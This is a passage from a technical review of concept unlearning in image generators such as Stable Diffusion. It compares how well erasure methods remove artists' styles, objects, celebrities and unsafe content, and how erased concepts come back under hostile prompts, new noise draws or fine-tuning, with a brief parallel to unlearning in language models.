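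In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after various methods had removed Van Gogh's style. They counted the style as present if a classifier trained on WikiArt ranked Van Gogh among the three most likely artists.

| Method | Van Gogh found, ordinary prompts | Van Gogh found, hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | |
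| AdvUnlearn | 6% | 40% |
| ESD | 16% | 76% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 32% | 92% |
| Concept Ablation | 52% | 94% |
| SPM | 64% | 94% |
| UCE | 78% | 100% |

AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder against hostile prompts, held up best, but even there the style came back in 40 percent of cases.

These figures may overstate how much the models remember. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, warn that an attack can succeed by fooling the detector, so they also check whether the picture still matches the prompt. Even a convincing picture doesn't prove that the model remembers the style, because a long enough search might find words that make an oracle combine its other styles into something like a Van Gogh. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Polowczyk and colleagues tried their hostile prompts on an oracle.

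Unlearning with more varied prompts seems to make removed concepts harder to recover. Pham and colleagues found their method much more robust to three recovery attacks than methods that rely on a keyword. They highlight nudity and the character Mario as examples, so the size of the benefit for styles is less clear.

### Other starting noise

A user who dislikes a picture can generate another from the same prompt, starting from different noise. Komaei Koma and colleagues tested whether this alone can bring back removed content, using 200 prompts that tend to produce nudity. They generated one picture per prompt with fixed noise, set aside the prompts that had already produced nudity, and tried the rest with 20 new draws of noise.

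Nudity reappeared in 55 percent of the new pictures for Forget-Me-Not, 25 percent for UCE, 7 percent for ESD and 1 percent for SalUn. The Forget-Me-Not figure is a little misleading because the method had hardly removed anything before this test. It had failed on about 152 of the 200 prompts, compared with 169 for the original model.

For ESD, the overall failure rate was 14 percent with the fixed noise and 12.75 percent across the 20 draws. One picture per prompt therefore gave a fair estimate of the average, but it couldn't show that any particular prompt was safe.

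The paper's main results for styles are ordinary UA and retention scores, and they don't include a comparable figure for prompts that had first seemed safe. UA is an average over many pictures, so it already reflects some of the variation in noise, but the style can still appear when the average is high. If a model has a UA of 98 percent and each picture is an independent draw, someone who generates 50 pictures has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one in the forgotten style.

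Li and colleagues searched for starting noise that would bring an erased concept back, and succeeded against all eight erasure methods they tested. We can infer little from a deliberate search about how often an ordinary user would see one return.

### Removing several styles in turn

Artists will ask for removal at different times, so a company may have to unlearn one style after another. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with six styles: Abstractionism, Byzantine, Cartoon, Cold Warm, Ukiyoe and Van Gogh. After each removal, they measured UA for every style removed so far. They also averaged the classifiers' accuracy on the remaining styles and the objects into a single retain accuracy.

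The table follows the first style removed and the retained content for three of the methods.

| Styles removed so far | ESD: UA of first style | ESD: retain accuracy | SalUn: UA of first style | SalUn: retain accuracy | UCE: UA of first style | UCE: retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 77% | 84% | 85% | 93% | 81% |
| 2 | 99% | 53% | 79% | 80% | 95% | 29% |
| 3 | 95% | 36% | 78% | 71% | 98% | 19% |
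| 4 | 87% | 25% | 65% | 65% | 96% | 15% |
| 5 | 81% | 19% | 67% | 63% | 97% | 13% |
| 6 | 75% | 13% | 64% | 60% | 98% | 11% |

When Zhang and colleagues used ESD or SalUn to remove styles one after another, the first style they had removed gradually came back. They call this a rebound and take it as a sign that the model had kept some knowledge of the style.

SalUn gives stronger evidence than ESD that a removed style can come back. By the sixth removal, the ESD model drew the right style or object for retained content only 13 percent of the time. Its unlearning accuracy (UA) could have fallen because the classifier tended to label ruined pictures as the first style, even if the model could no longer produce that style. The SalUn model still got 60 percent of the retained content right, so this is less likely to explain its rebound.

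UCE had no rebound, but its retain accuracy fell from 81 to 29 percent after the second removal. EraseDiff's retain accuracy fell from 89 to 14 percent after the third. UCE's high UA is therefore weak evidence of successful unlearning, since a model that fails to draw most things correctly will rarely draw the forgotten style either.

UCE's developers erased about 100 artists in a single edit without such a collapse. Repeated editing may do damage that one large edit avoids, or the substitute prompts that Zhang and colleagues used may again be the cause. They also tested only one set of six styles, and a different set or order might have changed when the collapse occurred.

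If the removal requests aren't urgent, a company could process them together. Li and colleagues used their method, CeFlune, to remove Van Gogh's style, nudity and three kinds of object at once. The average erasure rate was 84 percent, compared with 96 percent for separate removals. Most of the drop came from nudity and churches, and the rate for Van Gogh stayed at 89.5 percent or higher.

### Retraining on a few images

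People often fine-tune openly released models for their own purposes. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) was an early report that this can bring back removed concepts even when nobody is trying to recover them.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, measured the effect for Van Gogh. They retrained versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which seven methods had removed his style, using 50 generated images for each of ten related styles, such as Impressionism and Cubism. They screened these images to exclude any that looked like a Van Gogh. Then they generated 100 pictures from prompts that named him and ran a classifier on them.

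| Method | Van Gogh found before retraining | After 200 images | After 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECELER | 0% | 7% | 13% |
| ESD-u | 8% | 29% | 44% |
| EraseDiff | 13% | 54% | 60% |
| SalUn | 15% | 56% | 70% |
| UCE | 31% | 53% | 53% |
| SPM | 73% | 46% | 75% |
| Concept Ablation | 96% | 93% | 94% |

Concept Ablation and SPM had left most of the style in place, so there was little to bring back. The style returned most clearly with ESD-u, EraseDiff and SalUn, which had removed most of it. ESD-u is a version of ESD that changes weights outside the cross-attention layers.

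The retraining images contained no Van Goghs, so the style probably came back at least partly because it had been in the model all along. But nine of the 20 test prompts include the word "swirling", as in "Wheat field under swirling skies, Van Gogh style". Given such prompts, a model that had never seen his work, but had just trained on Expressionist and Neo-Impressionist pictures, might also produce images that the classifier labels as Van Gogh.

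*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) reports a similar test with 50 to 500 images. The style counted as revived once the classifier found it in at least 30 percent of pictures and the pictures matched their prompts almost as well as the original model's. With ESD-u, the style revived after 300 to 350 images, and the detection rate peaked at 71 percent. The rate peaked at 19 percent for ESD-x, the version that changes only cross-attention, and stayed at zero for RECELER.

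For UCE, the peak was 24 percent, whereas *The Illusion of Unlearning* found the style in 53 percent of pictures after retraining. The two UCE models already differed before retraining, at 11 and 31 percent, so the disagreement may come from the original edit rather than the retraining.

Aladawi and colleagues explain that ESD-u is weak because ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights that ESD-u changed. To recover the style in ESD-x, fine-tuning would have to restore the link between the painter's name and his style, and images of other styles do little to help. A model can therefore pass this test even if it retains most of its knowledge of the style.

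The paper also proposes a defence that takes about six minutes and makes the erasure harder to undo. It lowered the ESD-u peak to 28.6 percent. The paper counts this as complete protection because it is below the 30 percent threshold, but the style still appeared in more than a quarter of the pictures.

Other researchers retrain on the forgotten style itself. Polowczyk and colleagues started with six images, expanded them to 33 and used these to train a small adapter. They measure recovery as a share of what the model had lost:

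$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{found after retraining} - \text{found before}}{\text{found in original model} - \text{found before}}$$

For Van Gogh, ESD went from 16 to 28 percent, a recovery of 14 percent. Forget-Me-Not went from 32 to 52 percent, a recovery of 29 percent, and SPM rose by only four points. UCE, Concept Ablation and AdvUnlearn didn't change. The paper describes the style as "readily relearned", which fits its sample pictures better than it fits these numbers. The researchers suggest that the classifier struggled because the retrained models' paintings were unusually intense. By the same recovery measure, ESD regained 81 percent of its ability to draw parachutes.

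Li and colleagues retrained six erased models on 2,000 Van Gogh images. The style largely returned in five of them, but the sixth, AdvUnlearn, still kept it out of 72.5 percent of pictures, compared with 92 percent in the paper's ordinary test. AdvUnlearn may have resisted because it changes the text encoder, which would stay the same if retraining updated only the image network. The five recoveries are weak evidence that those models had retained the style, because 2,000 images are five times as many as UnlearnCanvas has for each style and may be enough to teach it from scratch.

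### The missing comparison with an oracle

Even a handful of images can teach a style to a model that never saw it, as the experiments with the photograph-only generator showed. Fast relearning is therefore evidence of retained knowledge only if the unlearned model learns faster than an oracle does. If $n(r)$ is the number of images a model needs before the classifier finds the style in a share $r$ of its pictures, the evidence would be

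$$n_{\text{unlearned}}(r) < n_{\text{oracle}}(r)$$

If an unlearned model reaches 50 percent after training on 10 images, and the oracle, which never saw the style, needs 40, the unlearned model probably retained some knowledge of the style. If the oracle also needs only 10, the test has found no evidence of leftover knowledge, even if the recovered pictures closely resemble the style.

None of the relearning results above includes this comparison, for Van Gogh or any other style. This is in large part because most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, and an oracle for it would require training the whole model again without Van Gogh.

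The comparison would take little compute on UnlearnCanvas, because training an oracle takes a few GPU-hours and relearning is brief. Murata and colleagues have already trained oracles for four of the six styles that Zhang and colleagues removed one after another (Abstractionism, Byzantine, Cartoon and Cold Warm), although their captions describe the styles instead of naming them. Both models would need the same images, captions and training settings, and several random seeds. The best styles to start with would be filters that are unlikely to be in Stable Diffusion's pretraining data, because pretraining could help an oracle relearn Van Gogh and so hide the unlearned model's advantage.

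Slow relearning is also ambiguous, because it can result from damage to the model as well as from forgetting. ScissorHands was among the hardest methods to reverse in Polowczyk and colleagues' tests on objects, but it had also badly damaged the model's other images. To separate forgetting from damage, an evaluator could teach the unlearned model and the oracle a style that neither has seen. If the unlearned model learns that style more slowly too, its slowness with the removed style may only mean that it has become worse at learning.

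The oracle would be just as useful when the retraining images leave out the forgotten style. An evaluator could retrain an oracle that never saw Van Gogh on the same Impressionist and Cubist pictures and count how often the classifier then finds Van Gogh's style in its output. If the rate rose from near zero to 40 percent, ESD-u's rise to 44 percent would no longer look like the recovery of something it had learned before unlearning.

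## What style results say about removing other content

A company that runs an image generator may have to remove a celebrity's face, a cartoon character or explicit images as well as an artist's style. A few studies have applied the same unlearning methods to several kinds of content, so we can check how well success on styles predicts success on other content.

### Styles and objects in the same benchmark

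UnlearnCanvas allows the most direct comparison between removing styles and removing objects because Zhang and colleagues used the same model, pictures and classifiers for both. To remove dogs, for example, they applied a method to the full model and checked whether prompts for dogs still produced them. They also checked whether the model could still produce the other 19 objects and the styles.

| Method | UA, styles | UA, objects | Other styles kept after removing a style | Other objects kept after removing an object | Styles kept after removing an object |
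|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 99% | 92% | 81% | 56% | 44% |
| UCE | 98% | 94% | 60% | 39% | 35% |
| ScissorHands | 96% | 81% | 80% | 81% | 68% |
| EraseDiff | 92% | 87% | 74% | 94% | 48% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 88% | 46% | 57% | 91% | 73% |
| SalUn | 86% | 87% | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| SPM | 61% | 71% | 92% | 91% | 82% |
| Concept Ablation | 61% | 47% | 96% | 90% | 82% |
| SEOT | 57% | 23% | 95% | 96% | 83% |

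Most methods that remove styles well also remove objects well. The rank correlation between unlearning accuracy (UA) on styles and UA on objects is 0.78. Forget-Me-Not is the main exception, with a UA of 88 percent on styles and 46 percent on objects.

Side effects carry over much less reliably. The share of other styles a method keeps when it removes a style has a rank correlation of only 0.35 with the share of other objects it keeps when it removes an object. ESD keeps 81 percent of other styles but 56 percent of other objects, while EraseDiff does better on objects. Damage across categories is even less predictable. After ESD removes a style, the model still draws the right object 94 percent of the time, but after ESD removes an object, the model draws the right style only 44 percent of the time.

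### One object in one style

Many real requests are narrower than a whole style or class of objects. Someone might want a generator to stop making nude pictures of them but not object to ordinary portraits. Zhang and colleagues tested a harmless version of this problem by removing a single combination of style and object, such as dogs in the Van Gogh style.

ESD scored 91 percent on unlearning accuracy (UA) for dogs in the Van Gogh style, but in effect it removed both dogs and Van Gogh. The model drew other objects in the Van Gogh style correctly less than 5 percent of the time, and dogs in other styles 15 percent of the time. UCE did similar damage and also ruined most unrelated pictures. SalUn and Forget-Me-Not kept between 62 and 71 percent of the neighbouring combinations, but they removed the target less than half the time. Of the four methods with a UA above 50 percent, EraseDiff best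 preserved the target style on other objects, at only 35 percent.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that ESD fails because it trains on a single prompt, which poorly defines the scope of the removal. The direction that ESD reverses for "dogs in Van Gogh style" probably moves images towards dogs in general as well as towards Van Gogh.

An oracle might also do badly on this test. It would be trained without the 20 pictures of Van Gogh dogs, but still on 380 other pictures with the Van Gogh filter and 1,200 other pictures of dogs. It could probably combine the two into a convincing Van Gogh dog, which would give it a UA close to zero. The same could happen with dangerous combinations, so an oracle is the wrong target when the aim is to prevent such pictures.

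### Characters, celebrities and unsafe images

In their work on TILDE, George and colleagues compared 11 methods on everyday objects, three styles, and a group they call characters (Brad Pitt, Lionel Messi, Mickey Mouse and Pikachu). Seven of the methods are shown below. "Related" content is closely similar to the target, such as the Pokémon Squirtle when the target is Pikachu.

| Method | Objects removed | Characters removed | Styles removed | Related characters kept | Related styles kept |
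|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TILDE | 97% | 99% | 88% | 64% | 76% |
| ScissorHands | 84% | 85% | 80% | 34% | 17% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 77% | 98% | 70% | 23% | 71% |
| UCE | 62% | 92% | 29% | 57% | 93% |
| Concept Ablation | 61% | 97% | 86% | 59% | 72% |
| MACE | 44% | 99% | 100% | 17% | 3% |
| EraseDiff | 39% | 52% | 32% | 78% | 85% |

UCE removed characters in 92 percent of images but styles in only 29 percent. MACE scored 44 percent on objects and had a perfect score on styles, but the style score comes from the wrecked model described earlier. Across all 11 methods, the rank correlation between object removal and style removal scores is 0.18. Without MACE it rises to 0.47, still well below the correlation on UnlearnCanvas.

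Characters seem easier to remove than styles, since nine of the 11 methods removed them in more than 90 percent of images. However, nine methods also kept fewer related characters than related styles. The cross-attention version of ESD kept 71 percent of related styles but only 23 percent of related characters, so testing it on styles alone would have greatly understated how much related content it can remove.

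Results also vary widely around the average within a category. UCE removed bananas in 93 percent of images and cats in 27 percent. Concept Ablation removed golf balls in 92 percent and dogs in 23 percent. With so few targets in each category, some of the apparent difference between objects and styles may come from the choice of targets.

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* covers more targets: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten characters and other pieces of intellectual property, and three kinds of unsafe content. It leaves out objects because few people would ask a company to remove something as general as a car. The table shows the share of images in which the target was still visible. SLD steers images away from the target during generation, and Selective Amnesia uses techniques designed to control what a network forgets as it learns new tasks.

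| Method | Celebrities | Styles | Intellectual property | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.8% | 63.8% | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| RECELER | 0.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| ESD | 8.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 34.3% |
| MACE | 0.2% | 19.6% | 5.0% | 34.4% |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.2% | 19.9% | 16.3% | 32.7% |
| SLD | 1.2% | 21.3% | 34.9% | 33.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 36.3% | 3.4% | 60.3% |
| Concept Ablation | 2.2% | 41.3% | 33.0% | 43.8% |

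UCE is the best method for celebrities, the second worst for styles, and close to useless for unsafe content. ESD comes second on styles and last on celebrities. The methods' ranking on styles has a correlation of 0.68 with their ranking on unsafe content, 0.57 with intellectual property and slightly below zero with celebrities. With only seven methods, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance.

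The evaluation also used different tools to check different categories, so small differences between columns mean little. A face detector checked the celebrities, a classifier for inappropriate images checked the unsafe content, and a general AI model checked the rest. But the difference in tools is unlikely to explain why RECELER left the target in 4 percent of style images and 27 percent of unsafe ones.

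Reworded prompts also affect the categories differently. Translating the prompts into five other European languages raised Concept Ablation's failure rate for celebrities from 2 to 13 percent. Its failure rate for styles fell, largely because the original model was worse at producing the styles in those languages. With hostile prompts, every method kept celebrities below 5 percent, but unsafe content appeared in 36 to 78 percent of images.

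### Why styles behave differently

A style covers the whole picture, while an object usually occupies part of it. A method can remove the style from a picture of a dog and leave the dog intact, but if it removes the dog, the model has to draw something else in its place. That may be why ESD, which doesn't specify a replacement, leaves so many pictures without a recognisable subject when it removes objects. ESD's weakest result in UnlearnCanvas was for "Sea", because the pictures it produced after the removal still looked like waves.

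Styles also have many near neighbours that can take their place. A picture that changes from one kind of impasto to another may still please the user, and an oracle does something similar. With other content, the neighbours can be surprising. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* reports that after Pikachu was removed, ESD's model managed to draw a banana in two out of ten attempts and RECELER's in one, compared with eight for the original model, probably because bananas are also yellow. Ten images per method is a small sample, but a test that looked only at other cartoon characters would have missed the problem.

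The limits of a style are hard to define, so partial removal is hard to judge. The AI model that judged styles for the benchmark was right 82.5 percent of the time on a separate collection of labelled AI art, while the face detector's reported accuracy is 98 percent. The limits of explicit and violent content are also unclear, and users can ask for it in countless ways without using an obvious word. The researchers suggest this is why every method did poorly on unsafe content.

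An experiment in *Obliviate* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) supports that explanation. It compared short and long descriptions of the target when removing content from generators that build an image from a sequence of small pieces. For explicit content on the Emu3-Gen model, a longer description reduced the detection rate from 28 to 5 percent. For the Coca-Cola logo, the short name worked better, leaving the logo in 4 percent of images, compared with 91 percent for a detailed description of the lettering. Most style tests give the method a short name and then use that name in the prompts, so their results are a better guide to removing targets like the logo than targets like nudity.

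### How much of a trace is tolerable

A painter who objects to AI imitations is mostly worried about how many there are, because cheap imitations can replace commissions. Unlearning that prevents 98 percent of them probably prevents most of the commercial harm. But a single convincing fake nude can be enough to harm the person it depicts, since anyone can copy it.

Repeated attempts also matter more here. RECELER left celebrities recognisable in only 0.8 percent of images, but 100 independent attempts at that rate would give about a 55 percent chance of at least one recognisable picture. The same rate would be excellent for a style, but it would not adequately protect a person whom somebody wants to harass.

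A single image of child sexual abuse can be a crime, so an evaluator needs to know whether the model can produce one at all, including under attack, rather than how often it does so on average. A test that finds no such images can't fully rule them out. Even if none of 1,000 test images contained the target, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 in a million. In many places, researchers can't legally generate this material, so they have to test with a substitute such as adult nudity. Any company relying on unlearning here would also need other safeguards around the model.

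### The same comparison in language models

Cho and colleagues also used FADE, their measure of distance from an oracle, to test language models on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all the facts, then used five methods to unlearn 1, 5 or 10 percent of them. A language model gives an exact probability for every answer, so they didn't need the approximation that FADE requires for diffusion models. They sampled 100 answers to each question and compared their probabilities under the unlearned model and the oracle.

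Two oracles with different seeds were closer to each other than any of the five methods got to an oracle. The distance from the oracle grew as unlearning went on with both gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forgotten facts, and gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on the retained facts. DPO and NPO, which are based on preferences between answers, often levelled off far from the oracle.

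TOFU's own measure, forget quality, was much more encouraging. It tests whether the unlearned model and the oracle treat a fixed set of reference answers alike, and zero is the best score. After gradient ascent on 1 percent of the facts, the score improved from −20.7 to −5.0, but the model still gave some of the original answers word for word. When Cho and colleagues calculated the score with the original answers instead of paraphrases, it dropped to −31.1. UA similarly gives good scores to models that behave quite unlike an oracle.

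Pretraining can't have taught a model about TOFU's invented authors, but a model can still guess facts about them. Yang and Yeung found that TOFU's oracle gave the forgotten answers a much higher probability than a model would give answers about new facts, because the retained authors' biographies follow similar patterns. An image oracle may be guessing in the same way when it draws a Monet using what it learned from the Impressionism filter.

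In the same July 2026 study, where retraining the oracle on identical data shifted its results, Yang and Yeung also tested the oracles against fixed pass marks for forgetting, keeping other facts, and returning to the full model's behaviour after relearning. Across 45 combinations of model and seed, the oracle passed every test only once. Even the full model, which had unlearned nothing, met the mark for keeping other facts in only four cases. A pass mark set without checking it against an oracle may therefore reject a perfect result. In Cho and colleagues' style experiment, for example, the oracles scored 93 percent accuracy on other styles, so they would have failed a rule requiring 95 percent.

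Yang and Yeung tested methods that pull a language model back towards its state before it learned the facts. On TOFU, these came much closer to the oracle than methods that only suppress the answers. But when the researchers tried one of them on their own invented facts, retraining the whole model with it often left knowledge that reworded questions could bring out.

With both text and images, a model can pass a test built on fixed references and remain far from an oracle, and an evaluator needs several oracles to know how close is close enough. This agreement suggests that the problems are fairly general, but it doesn't tell us which image method to use. The language experiments tested different methods, and FADE scores for sentences and pictures aren't on the same scale.

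### Other generators and broader benchmarks

Nearly all the image results above come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) calls version 1.4 the most widely used model in earlier erasure studies. George and colleagues tried TILDE on versions 1.4, 1.5, 2 and 3, and on each the target appeared in at most 1 percent of images afterward. That is encouraging, but the only target was Pikachu, and most methods remove characters easily, so the result is weak evidence about whether styles would be equally easy to remove from newer models.

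Researchers have started to test unlearning in flow-matching models on several kinds of content. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) removes nudity, 12 kinds of object and three artists' styles without training. *EraseAnything++* (2026) uses 100 artists to erase and another 100 to keep, and also tests abstract ideas and relationships between things. It scores the artists' styles with CLIP instead of UA.

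Autoregressive generators are a bigger departure from Stable Diffusion. They cut an image into small pieces called tokens and predict them one at a time, much as a language model predicts words. One of them, Liquid, uses 1,024 tokens for each picture. Obliviate adapts ESD's idea to these models. At each position $k$, it trains the model towards the scores

$$z_{\text{target}} = z(x_{<k}, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big(z(x_{<k}, c) - z(x_{<k}, \varnothing)\big)$$

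where $x_{<k}$ is the part of the image generated so far, $c$ is the unwanted content, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt and $\eta$ is the strength of the push. Both predictions have to start from the same unfinished image. When they came from separate images, training ruined the model before it removed the target.

Shakibania and colleagues tested the method on three autoregressive models.

| Target and measure | Liquid, before → after | Emu3-Gen, before → after | Janus-Pro, before → after |
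|---|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola logo, share of images | 95% → 5% | 99% → 4% | 88% → 0.2% |
| Explicit content, share of images | 46% → 4% | 46% → 5% | 62% → 18% |
| Gore, share of images | 88% → 39% | 87% → 57% | 95% → 78% |
| Van Gogh's style, CLIP similarity | 24.5 → 20.5 | 27.3 → 22.9 | 25.7 → 21.1 |

The logo almost disappeared, while gore was still visible in most images from two of the three models. The style result is harder to compare with these, because we can't tell from a four-point drop in CLIP similarity whether Van Gogh's style is gone. The ranking of methods also depended on the target. On Emu3-Gen, ordinary fine-tuning removed slightly more of Van Gogh's style than Obliviate did, but it left the logo in 64 percent of images. Removing several things at once was also a problem on Janus-Pro, where the average detection rate was zero after one or two kinds of object were removed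 but 48 percent after five.

These models could be useful for work with oracles. Like language models, they give an exact probability for a sequence of tokens, so an evaluator could calculate FADE without the ELBO.

Benchmarks are also becoming broader. *EMMA* (2025) covers 206 targets, including 79 objects and 40 styles from UnlearnCanvas, along with celebrities, unsafe content and copyrighted material. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) criticises an earlier study for using Van Gogh as its only style and three white men as its only celebrities. It tests four artists, but all four are famous.

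The preference for famous artists is partly practical, since nobody can test the removal of a style that the model can't draw. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) leaves out styles because Stable Diffusion 1.4 doesn't draw a wide range of them consistently. For objects, it keeps the 130 categories that the model draws most recognisably. Selecting targets this way makes the scores easier to interpret, but it biases the evidence towards content that the model draws very well. A more typical removal request would come from a working illustrator with a few hundred pictures online, and these benchmarks provide much less evidence about that case.
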